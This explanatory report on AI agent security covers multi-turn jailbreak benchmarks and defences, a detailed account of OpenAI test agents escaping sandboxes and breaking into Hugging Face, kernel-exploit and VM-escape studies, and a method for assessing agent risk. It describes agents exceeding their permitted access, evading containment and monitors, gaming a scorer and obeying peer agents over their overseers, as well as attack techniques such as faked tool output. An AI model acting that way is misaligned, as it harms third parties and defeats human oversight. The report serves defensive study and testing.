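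| Test | Success with one message | Success with several |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STAC, 390 of the cases | 72.8% | 95.1% |
| MT-AgentRisk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 72% |
| MT-AgentRisk, GPT-5.2 | about 37% | 51% |
| MT-AgentRisk, DeepSeek V3.2 | about 80% | 89% |
| DecompBench, six of seven models | at most 2.8% | 42.7% to 68.3% |
| DecompBench, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |
| APort Vault, payments to forbidden recipients | 0.03% | 0.35% |

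The increase on MT-AgentRisk averaged 16 points across six models. It was largest for terminal tasks, at 28.8 points. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest this is because terminal commands are easy to combine.

The DecompBench results are the most relevant to current agents because the models tested include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. Six of the seven models refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the tasks when they saw them whole, but only between 5.5% and 16.6% when they saw them in pieces, even though refusing any one of the six or so requests counted as a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer of the split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5, but Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking rather than caution.

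Splitting a task also makes it easier. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused fewer than a quarter of the whole tasks, yet it completed only 15.7% of them, so it mostly failed for lack of skill. Its success rate doubled when somebody else did the planning. The same help must account for some of the increase in the other models' success rates, but it can't account for most of it, because those models refused whole tasks so often.

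### One trick behind most of a gap

The results differed in the contest replays. Replaying only the last message led to a payment to a forbidden recipient in 10 of about 39,000 attempts, while replaying the whole series did so in 130 of about 37,500. The second rate is much higher, but 111 of the 130 payments came from a group of 103 similar attacks by people in eight sessions. These attackers had typed fake output from the recipient-checking tool, so that the payee seemed to have passed. This worked on seven of the 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, and failed on the other seven, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

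For every other type of attack, the longer version made little difference. Uchibeke concludes that a few similar attacks can largely determine an average, and recommends reporting results by technique. The same could be true of other benchmarks, whose tasks often come from a small set of templates.

These attacks may understate what a determined person could do. The contestants wrote them for a different agent, and a replay can't adapt when the new agent answers differently. In tests described in *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), the attacking model adapted its follow-up messages, and agents completed substantially more illicit tasks than they did after single prompts.

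More steps do not always weaken an agent's defences. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often eight models refuse tasks from AgentHarm, a set of openly harmful tasks, in single-turn and multi-turn form. The rates differed by about six percentage points on average, with four models refusing more in the multi-turn form and four refusing less. The two forms used different prompts and tools, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, the result fits the idea that agents have trouble mainly when the harmful goal is not stated openly, rather than when the task takes many steps.

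Some evidence also comes from computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), the user's instructions were harmless and the harmful content was in the environment. Dividing the work into subtasks made the agents more likely to pursue a harmful objective they would otherwise have refused. This is closer to a private owner's situation, because the person giving the instructions means no harm.

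### How fair are the comparisons?

A fair comparison keeps the goal, the tools and the number of attempts the same. MT-AgentRisk and DecompBench do this, but the longer version of STAC allows up to three attempts. All four tests also change something else.

| Test | What else differs in the longer version | Tools | How researchers determined success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAC | Extra attempts and a pre-written history | Simulated | GPT-4.1 judged it |
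| MT-AgentRisk | A disguise for the harmful part | Real | GPT-4.1 judged it, and agreed with people 94% of the time |
| DecompBench | A ready-made plan | Real | Fixed rules for three quarters of the checks, GPT-4o for the rest |
| APort Vault | Earlier messages that the last one may depend on | Simulated | The record of completed payments |

In STAC, the second and third messages raised average success by 11 points across all cases. The gap between the single-message and multi-message versions was 22 points, so a good part of that gap may come from repeated attempts.

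In MT-AgentRisk, about 70% of the multi-turn versions hide the harmful part behind an extra layer, such as a harmless-looking name, and the rest break it into pieces. Nobody tested the same disguise in a single message. One experiment in the study does separate length from disguise, by inserting simple, unrelated jobs between the existing messages of 70 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then completed the harmful tasks more often, although the attack had not changed.

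Other results suggest that a well-made single message can do nearly as well as several. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), researchers trained one attacking model to use up to three messages and another to use a single message with a larger text allowance. On the hardest tasks, the first peaked at a 77.4% success rate and the second at 73.1%. Li, He and colleagues tried MT-AgentRisk's method in their own environments, where it succeeded 53.2% of the time, while their single-message attacks had reached 72.8%. The sets of cases differed in size, but the result casts doubt on the number of messages as the main cause of success.

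Most of these figures come from single runs. Li, Yu and colleagues repeated their tests three times on 100 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 43% with one message and 88% with several, with little variation between runs. This 45-point gap is much wider than the 27-point gap on the full set, so the subset was probably unusual. The repeated runs are good evidence that the results are stable, but not that the true gap is 45 points.

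Using a model to judge whether an attack succeeded can introduce errors. When Uchibeke compared two judge models' verdicts with payment records, one model had recognized 99.1% of the confirmed unauthorized payments and the other only 64.4%. STAC's main results depend on a single judge, GPT-4.1, which also planned the attacks, and the researchers have not yet compared its verdicts with human judgments. Uchibeke has an interest in his results because his company designed the payment check that his study evaluates. His comparison between short and long attacks does not involve that check.

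### Can a prompt make an agent use the history?

The easiest way to defend an agent is to tell it to consider the whole conversation. Li, He and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 with all 483 STAC cases.

| Defence | What it adds to the agent's instructions | Attack success after one message | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks that set the user's text apart from the system's instructions | 85.3% | 92.5% |
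| Failure modes | Ten types of mistake to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarization | A request to sum up what the user has been trying to achieve | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Reasoning | A request to weigh harms and benefits over the whole conversation before each tool call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| ToolShield | Safety lessons from earlier attacks in the same environments | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Summarization and reasoning, which direct the agent to the history, both helped more than spotlighting or the list of mistakes. But the benefit of reasoning mostly disappeared once the attacker could try again. Results on three other models were similar, with final success rates between 74.3% and 92.5% under the four defences other than ToolShield.

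The attacker did 7 to 10 points worse when the researchers showed it the exact text of the defence. It began to argue openly against the defence rather than letting the conversation lead naturally to the last step, and this gave the agent new reasons to refuse. A more skilful attacker might avoid this mistake.

ToolShield, by Li, Yu and colleagues, has the agent try out risky uses of a tool in a sandbox before deployment and write down lessons, which are then added to its prompt. On MT-AgentRisk, this cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 72% to 22%, and the average reduction across models was 30 percentage points. With ToolShield, Claude refused none of 170 ordinary tasks, and its success rate on them barely changed, from 95.3% to 94.1%. ToolShield had a smaller effect on STAC, which suggests that the lessons work less well against sequences whose steps all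 look harmless, although the models tested were also different.

### Defences inside the model

Three defences work on the model's internal state, the numbers it computes as it reads. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) suggests this could help because a model may comply even when its internal state contains signs of harm. In chat models without tools, these signs became clearer as an attack went on, but they were only weakly connected to refusal.

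Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) add a small component that reads the whole history before each action in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*. It condenses the history into eight vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them to the model along with the conversation. The researchers first stated each harmful goal plainly to the same model and collected its safe responses. They then trained the component to make the model respond the same way when it saw the goal only in pieces spread across the conversation.

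They trained it on 55 file-system tasks from MT-AgentRisk and tested it on 295 tasks with other tools. They prepared two rival defences, ToolShield and MAGE, on the same 55 tasks. MAGE uses a second model to keep a security memory and judge each pending action.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.0% | 41.0% | 63.4% |
| ToolShield | 51.9% | 26.1% | 49.2% |
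| MAGE | 25.4% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Dai and colleagues' defence | 6.1% | 0.0% | 6.8% |

The defense interfered little with ordinary work. The defended agent refused none of 50 harmless tasks, while MAGE wrongly refused five. With so few tasks, the defended agent's true rate of false refusals could still be as high as 6%. Each action took 16% to 24% longer.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could weaken the defence by adding up to eight harmless requests to the history. The overall attack success rate stayed between 6.7% and 10.0%. Successful attacks on the ten file-system tasks rose from zero to two or three, but these numbers are too small to show whether the added requests weakened the defence.

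The defence did much less against planted instructions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark where the attack arrives in a tool's output, it cut the attack success rate from 20.7% to 13.1% with Qwen3.5-9B. MAGE cut the rate to 1.2%, but the agent completed only 69.1% of its ordinary tasks, down from 83.5%. These figures matter more for a private assistant than those in the table, because planted text is its main danger.

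Wang and colleagues' defence is a monitor called DART. After each new message or tool result, it measures how far the model's internal state has moved in a direction associated with harm and adds this to a running total. When the total crosses a threshold, DART inserts a reminder that points to the message or result that contributed most.

Ordinary tool use also shifts the model's internal state slightly, and over a long run these shifts can hide an attack. Wang and colleagues therefore remove the shifts typical of harmless runs from the measurement. On ASEval, where only one or two harmful instructions appear in an otherwise ordinary run, this raised the share of attacks that DART caught from between 7% and 40%, depending on the model, to between 60% and 85%.

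Across six models on MT-AgentRisk, DART reduced attack success from 84% to 25%, while ToolShield reduced it to 55%. DART flagged every attack, so the remaining attacks succeeded because models ignored its reminder. Qwen3-32B still complied in 53% of cases. Stopping the agent when DART flagged a run would have prevented these attacks, but it would also have stopped the 12% of harmless runs that DART flagged by mistake. Even the reminder alone reduced the share of harmless runs that ended without a refusal from 93% to 85%. Monitoring added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step.

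DART's 25% is not comparable with the figures from Dai and colleagues because the two studies define a successful attack differently. Dai and colleagues required the agent to complete the harmful task, while Wang and colleagues counted every run whose final reply was not a refusal. The second measure includes runs in which the agent tried to do harm and failed, and would exclude runs in which it did harm and then refused.

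Luo and colleagues tested their step-by-step detector on command-line agents, using 194 tasks, about half of them malicious. It classified 97% of steps correctly. When it detected danger, the system altered the model's internal state before the next command, which cut average attack success by about 73%. However, they measured this effect on the first harmful step of each task, not over complete runs. Another model also had to search for the right strength of intervention each time.

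All three defences need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't add them itself. The tests used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and some, such as Llama-3.1-8B, were already old. It is unknown whether the defences would work as well on the strongest current models.

They would also have had little information to use in DecompBench, where each request reached an agent with no memory of the others. A log of each user's requests could link them, but Kothamasu and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or even several models. Their effects still combine in the files and databases that the agent changes, since each request builds on what earlier ones left there.

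## Can agents gain privileges that nobody gave them?

In DecompBench, a language model splits a harmful task among agents that have no information about one another. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI planned an attack and divided up the work themselves. They were taking a test of hacking skills in isolated sandboxes, and over several days they got onto the internet and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face or given them access to its systems.

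Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, before Hugging Face or OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### What the agents were allowed to do

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task points an agent to a software vulnerability, which it must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI gave each agent its own container with a command line and other tools, but no internet access and no way to contact the other agents.

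The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Until early July, the agents shared one credential for it. Artifactory could contact the internet to fetch packages. It therefore acted on the agents' requests with a right they lacked, much like Hardy's compiler.

### From the package service to the internet

The trouble began in May, during training on tasks unrelated to hacking. One agent needed documents from the internet to complete a spreadsheet. It had no internet access, so it tried to attack Artifactory to get them, but failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. The notes broke the separation between agents without exploiting a software flaw, because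 the shared credential let all the agents write to the same place.

By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through Artifactory. An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity around the same time. On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym used another flaw to turn their shared credential into an administrator's. This traditional vertical escalation let them run their own code inside Artifactory.

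The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff said the run could continue, and the agents carried on until Artifactory failed under the load on July 4. OpenAI investigated the outage, found that someone had taken over the service with administrator rights, and took it offline.

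Stopping that run in June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from runs that began on July 7 or later. But if OpenAI had treated the alert as a containment failure, it would have had a reason to keep the tests closed until it understood how the agents were communicating. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. An internal team had seen the board in May, and the on-call responders had seen it in June.

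OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credential, blocked the known route to administrator rights and restarted the tests on July 7. By the end of July 8, agents had regained internet access through a different flaw and set up a new message board.

On July 9, one agent gained root on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, and a second agent did the same that night. The second agent then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt even though the agent fully controlled the machine, but they left open a route through another service, Artifactory, and the agent got out that way.

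### From exposed credentials to cluster administration

On July 10, an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Anyone who held them could upload data to Hugging Face as those users, including agents with no connection to the account owners. The colleague's key in Lim and Neo's test also worked for whoever held it.

Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that users upload. On July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in the processing software, and a production worker (a program that handles part of the processing) returned private information, including credentials. That afternoon, agents used another flaw to run commands on a worker. They eventually ran code on 41 workers.

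Agents used the workers' credentials to enter other systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters, which are groups of machines under common management. They also gained root on at least one production machine. Their access varied by cluster. OpenAI describes their rights in one as equivalent to an administrator's but read-only. In another, an agent started a program that could reach the host machine's files, so the agents could change things as well as view them.

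Hugging Face's log of the attack contains more than 17,000 events. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) puts the number of recovered actions at about 17,600. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and obtained credentials for cloud accounts, databases and the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

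Some access controls worked. When one agent ran code on a worker and obtained temporary credentials for the machine, least privilege limited the damage. The credentials covered little beyond the machine itself, and Hugging Face's systems denied the agent's requests for wider access.

OpenAI still did not know that its agents were involved. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected its own data.

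### Root inside OpenAI

The alert that led OpenAI to its agents concerned an attack separate from the one on Hugging Face, and SecurityWeek also describes the two as unrelated. On July 19, agents discovered that the machine hosting their sandbox ran a Linux kernel with a publicly known flaw. They adapted an existing exploit, escaped a container and gained root access to the machine. From there, they moved through connected systems and became administrators of a research cluster.

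The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They became root on the machine at 15:59. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, three minutes after an agent solved a task in the intended way. The alert came almost four hours before the agents became root, so a faster shutdown could have prevented them from gaining root access.

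On the same day, agents based on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory. The keys still worked after the earlier runs had ended, and the new agents used them to create new administrator credentials. When OpenAI cleaned up the system, it removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

### Why did the agents do it?

No outside adversary prompted these agents, contrary to what Ji and colleagues assume. OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior partly to training and partly to the test conditions.

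Training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. In one exercise, an agent had to make a post on a local social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had root privileges, gave itself root access and changed the time. In another exercise, an agent had to recreate a hidden program. It used a flaw in the test setup to access the original and copied it into its answer. Both agents received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely.

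OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the attack and found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. The increase is consistent with the model learning to look for unauthorized access during training, but it doesn't show how far training was responsible for the July attack.

The model was an internal research prototype, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Persistence became a problem when a task had no known solution. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products allow. The longer the agents could work, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the message board.

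Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of creating the main July message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they concluded from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They hoped records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how this check worked.

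The agents broke into another company to learn about a check that OpenAI's scorer did not include. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions online, although it also describes their mistake about the scorer. The difference matters for prevention, because keeping the answers off the internet would remove only one of the two motives. METR bases its explanation on what the agents wrote as they worked, which is more direct evidence of their motives than their actions alone. But to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts, its investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they acknowledge were often unreliable.

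### How one agent's decision became many

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 took part in the message board and about 700 in the attack, according to METR. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly.

The agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR found that they joined anyway because the research seemed useful to the group and because they tended to help their peers. Some risked ruining their own chance of completing a task by running experiments to give the others information. An agent that maximized only its own score would have had little reason to do this.

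OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorization and continued, although the second had no authority to grant it. This incident is stronger evidence than VirusTotal's malicious skills that one agent's output can lead another to misuse its access, and in this case nobody had planted the instruction.

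One agent called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined to take part, and others objected to particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data. These refusals had little effect on the overall attack because other agents could continue with the credentials and tools already on the board.

### How much did missing safeguards matter?

OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work in order to measure the models' full hacking ability. The agents also ran without the system prompt used in OpenAI's products and without auto-review, in which a second model examines tool calls that need higher permissions.

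After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task. The company found that the product's system prompt and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined.

These results suggest that people using OpenAI's ordinary products face a much lower risk than the July attack implies. But OpenAI saw the hundredfold reduction in some conditions, and other tasks may not show a similar one. Rare failures also matter when tens of thousands of agents are running. A single agent found the 14 credentials, and its post made them available to the rest.

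### A warning shot or a failure to separate systems?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and believes highly capable agents can now get around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, also calls it "a major warning shot".

The security engineer Marius Horatau instead reads it as an ordinary failure to segregate systems. The record contains evidence for both readings.

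| Boundary | Ordinary weakness | What the agents did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between agents | They all used the same package service | Turned the service into a message board |
| Between the sandbox and the internet | The sandbox could reach a service that could reach the internet | Found unknown flaws in the service, including a new way out after OpenAI's repairs |
| Hugging Face user accounts | Working credentials were available in public | Found the credentials and shared them |
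| Hugging Face production systems | Workers that handled outsiders' data held credentials for other systems | Found unknown flaws in the data-processing software |
| OpenAI's own machine on July 19 | Its kernel had a publicly known flaw | Adapted an existing exploit |

Each boundary had a weakness that security engineers would recognize. Elastic calls the path through Hugging Face "familiar" and says its existing detection rules cover such behavior. Elastic sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in saying this, but OpenAI agrees in its own report that least privilege, separation of systems and strong authentication are still vital.

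The events of July 9 also support Horatau. An agent with root on its virtual machine still could not reach the internet until it went through Artifactory. If the sandboxes had had no route to a service with internet access, the agents could have damaged their own environment but would probably not have reached Hugging Face. Known methods could have provided better separation. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment and strengthened isolation.

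But Horatau's reading doesn't explain why a weakness led to an attack that nobody intended. A minor configuration error often does a company no harm because no attacker happens to find it. Here, the company's own test ran thousands of agents that searched persistently and shared what they found. OpenAI had taken the common precaution of sending package requests through an internal service rather than letting sandboxes contact public ones, but the agents found flaws in that service that its maker didn't know about.

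OpenAI has reason to prefer the warning-shot reading, since it draws attention to the power of its models and away from the June alert. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called the company's July announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. The August report is more open about OpenAI's mistakes. It discloses the decision to let the June run continue and acknowledges that some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

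Poor separation better explains how far the agents got, while their skill and persistence better explain why they tried at all. The test conditions were unusual because OpenAI had told the agents to hack something and had removed many safeguards. But agents also tried to get around their access limits during the spreadsheet and protein tasks in May, which had no hacking goal.

### Can agents find new privilege flaws?

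Careful maintenance would remove most of the danger if agents could exploit only known weaknesses, but the July agents also found new ones. The incident reports don't show how much work it took to find a typical flaw. OpenAI published a clearer measure on November 4 in a study of the Linux kernel, *A thousand fewer paths to root*.

The study used an automated system of agents that searched the kernel for vulnerabilities, checked whether they were real, assessed whether an attacker could exploit them and wrote patches. In one run, the system confirmed and wrote patches for 948 local privilege-escalation flaws, at a cost of $1.2 million in model use. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI Research* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw and reports that the agents built a working exploit for each.

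The system identified 1,724 flaws in total, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which quotes the news site Axios. It could use about 55% of them to become root. At least ten of its techniques were previously unknown. Human researchers reviewed the findings before sending flaw reports and proposed fixes to the kernel's maintainers.

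"Local" means the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. That can be a serious obstacle for an outsider, but an agent with a command line can do this from the start. A container offers limited protection because it shares the host's kernel, although its restrictions may prevent the agent from exploiting some of the flaws.

The $1,280 figure is an average over a large search, so someone who spends that much on a small search might not find a kernel flaw. But an attacker needs only one flaw that works on the target, not 948. According to Kovacs, the model was unreleased when OpenAI ran the study, which limited who could repeat it at the time.

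Anthropic has reported similar abilities in its own models. It says Claude Mythos Preview, without human help, created exploits that gained higher privileges on Linux and other operating systems. In another test, the model combined four browser vulnerabilities in an exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. These tests measured skill, whereas Anthropic's earlier report that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes got around restrictions to achieve a user's goal described unprompted behavior.

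### Escaping a virtual machine

The Claude Cowork escape in July 2026 is weak evidence that agents leave a virtual machine on their own initiative, because the researchers at Accomplish AI chose the goal. They used a Linux kernel flaw that the kernel's developers had fixed in mid-June. The headline of SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* is therefore misleading, since a zero-day is a flaw that has no fix when attackers begin to exploit it.

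Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a more direct test of an agent's skill. A researcher asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from the kind of virtual machine that the researcher normally used as a sandbox. The model escaped three times, and the researcher improved the computer's defenses after each of the first two escapes:

1. On the original system, the model used recently disclosed flaws in the host's kernel.
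2. After a full update, it used disclosed flaws whose fixes had not yet reached the update system, or that nobody had classified as security problems.
3. After the researcher rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, it found several previously unknown flaws.

The model worked by itself for hours and abandoned approaches that failed. A test on one researcher's computer cannot show how often such attempts succeed, and other virtual machine software might have been harder to escape. But the test is evidence against relying on updates alone, since the researcher had installed the newest version before the third escape.

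## How can the risk of a privileged agent be assessed?

Software updates did not keep GPT-5.6-Cyber inside its virtual machine, so an assessment that looks only for known flaws can miss a serious danger. A safer approach is to start from the agent's rights, work out what harm they make possible, and then test what the agent does with them:

1. List every right and credential that the agent can reach.
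2. List every input that someone without those rights can influence.
3. Work out which effects become possible when the rights and inputs combine.
4. Run whole tasks in a copy of the environment.
5. Record what changed on the system.

### Listing rights and inputs

Goel's six classes of risk can serve as headings for the inventory.

| Risk class | What to list |
| --- | --- |
| Capability–intent mismatch | Tools that can do more than the task needs |
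| Ambient authority leakage | Credentials, network access and system rights that every tool inherits |
| Indirect secret exposure | Logs, error messages and service responses that may contain keys |
| State persistence and propagation | Files, settings and databases that the agent can change and that other programs or later sessions use |
| Prompt injection and instruction override | Every source of text that outsiders can write to |
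| Composition and chaining | Tools whose combined effect differs from the effect of each one alone |

The classes overlap, so a release pipeline whose logs contain a key belongs to several of them. Goel leaves out software flaws, so an assessor has to add those separately, including any missing kernel or sandbox updates.

Credentials are easy to overlook because many belong to programs rather than people. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, recommends cataloging roles, access keys, service accounts, chains of trust between services, and the tokens that let one program act for another. The assessor needs to know what each one gives access to and when it expires. The keys that OpenAI's agents left in Artifactory still worked after the runs that created them ended.

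The assessor should check these rights on the running system, both as root and under the agent's ordinary account. An inventory copied from Anthropic's description of Cowork would have omitted the virtual machine's connection to the Mac's whole file system, which only root was supposed to use.

The list of inputs should include internal places where other agents can write, even those that look like infrastructure. OpenAI's package service, for example, became a source of instructions once agents began leaving notes there.

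### Working out the possible effects

The third step combines the two lists. The company agent from the earlier example, which reads customer records and syncs a folder to a partner, might also be able to delete backups and edit its own settings.

| Effect to prevent | Rights that make it possible | What could set it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The partner receives a private record | Read records, write to the folder, sync it | A planted instruction, or an ordinary mistake |
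| The company loses its records for good | Delete records and their backups | An unclear request to free up space |
| An outsider gains lasting influence | Read outside email, change the agent's settings | A planted instruction in an email |

The take-grant model can help find routes that the table omits. This step can also make some tests unnecessary. For example, if no task requires the agent to delete backups, the company can remove that right without first measuring how often the agent would misuse it.

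### Running tasks in a sealed copy

The copy needs realistic files, fake customer records and credentials that work nowhere else. It also needs a stand-in for the partner's server that records whatever the agent sends, so that the tester can observe the disclosure in the shared-folder example.

Testing an agent in an environment that can reach real systems is dangerous. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a hacking challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. These actions included an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project and a campaign to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The test environment gave the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape the sandbox.

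The tests should include ordinary tasks as well as attacks, since an agent that refuses everything would look safe on attacks alone. They should also include requests with unclear limits and cases where the agent's own credential fails. Each test should start from a clean copy of the system, but a test of memory has to keep the same copy for several sessions, because resetting it would erase a planted note before it could have any effect.

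### Why the agent's reply is poor evidence

*ASEval* (Ma, Du et al., 2026) describes a test in which an agent told the user only that it had submitted some diagnostics, but its tool calls had sent credentials to an outside server. Anyone who judged the run by the reply would have called it safe. An agent can also refuse in words after it has already carried out the action.

Pirch and colleagues therefore measured effects on the machine. They used eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, to record events such as file writes and network connections. They then compared these events with rules, such as a list of places where the agent was allowed to write. Recording events as they happen also catches changes that the agent later reverses, which an inspection at the end would miss.

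The monitor had to follow more than one process because an agent can start other programs. When an agent uses Docker, a separate service starts the programs, so they do not appear under the agent's own process. The researchers added filters for both cases. They also installed each agent in a virtual machine and restored the machine to a saved snapshot before every run, so that changes from one attack could not affect the next.

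Kernel records also have gaps. They can show that the agent contacted a cloud service, but not that it deleted a database there, so the tester needs that service's logs too. They also don't show whether a file the agent wrote contains private data. To help detect this, the tester can put false records with distinctive names in the copy and search for those names in everything that leaves it.

### ASEval: testing whole trajectories

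Ma and colleagues built ASEval to test complete trajectories automatically. It covers three classes of risk:

- **Boundary breach** includes leaving the sandbox and gaining higher privileges.
- **Persistent-state corruption** includes installing a malicious skill and planting false memories.
- **Harmful operation** includes leaking credentials and deleting files.

Language models wrote 742 harmless tasks, each with a working folder and a conversation of several messages. One of these models, Claude Opus 4.5, then added something harmful to a message, to material the agent would read, or to several turns. This produced 1,512 risk cases, of which 786 used known prompt-injection techniques and 726 exploited features particular to agents, such as memory, skills and long sessions.

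The researchers ran the cases on OpenClaw with 11 models, using a new container for each case. They ran every risk case three times. The table gives the share of cases in which the intended harm occurred.

| Model | Known techniques, at least one run | Agent-specific, at least one run | Agent-specific, all three runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2% | 15.2% | 2.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 5.6% | 16.7% | 4.0% |
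| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.9% | 19.7% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.9% | 60.5% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 45.3% | 77.7% | 43.7% |
| Average of all 11 | 22.9% | 47.4% | 21.8% |

GPT-5.4 has since had several successors, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging current models. The low failure rates were not the result of models refusing to work, since GLM-5.1 completed 94.6% of the harmless tasks, the highest share of any model, and GPT-5.4 completed 85.0%.

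Average failure rates can hide dangerous weaknesses. In the agent-specific privilege-escalation cases, failure rates ranged from 0% to 68.8% across models. GPT-5.4, the safest model overall, still failed a third of the malicious-skill cases.

Success rates also varied with how the harmful material reached the agent. Attacks spread over several turns succeeded at least once in 51.3% of cases, compared with 40.9% for a single user message and 13.6% for material that the agent read during its work. The cases differed in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison. For a private assistant with a well-meaning owner, the 13.6% figure is the most relevant.

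But one case of this kind worked on all 11 agents. A document in the working folder contained false rules about what to include in documentation. When the user asked each agent to save the document's conventions, it saved these rules to memory. A summary in the next turn leaked nothing, but when the user later asked for a guide for a new colleague, every agent included full credentials. A test that ended after the summary would not have detected the leak.

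Claude Opus 4.5 judged the runs from the complete record of messages, tool calls and results. A person independently labeled 200 records and disagreed with the model on seven about whether the harm had occurred. This is good agreement, but the same model had also written the harmful material, and both relied on the agent's record rather than the state of the machine. Both could therefore miss an attack like AutoJack, in which a web page acts without a further tool call.

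Ma and colleagues also tried two ready-made guard models, which classify each turn as safe or unsafe. The guards flagged between 2.7% and 17.8% of harmful runs, depending on the agent and the type of attack.

### How many runs are enough?

Pirch and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if it failed three times. An attack with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt would fail all three about 34% of the time (0.7³) and be wrongly counted as blocked.

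Repeated attempts on the same case are often far from independent. In ASEval's agent-specific cases, the average failure rate per run was about 34%. If every case had that same chance of failing in each of three independent runs, 72% of cases would have failed at least once and 4% all three times. The actual figures were 47.4% and 21.8%, so some cases failed reliably while many never failed. The assessor should find and fix the reliable failures rather than treat the average as a property of the agent.

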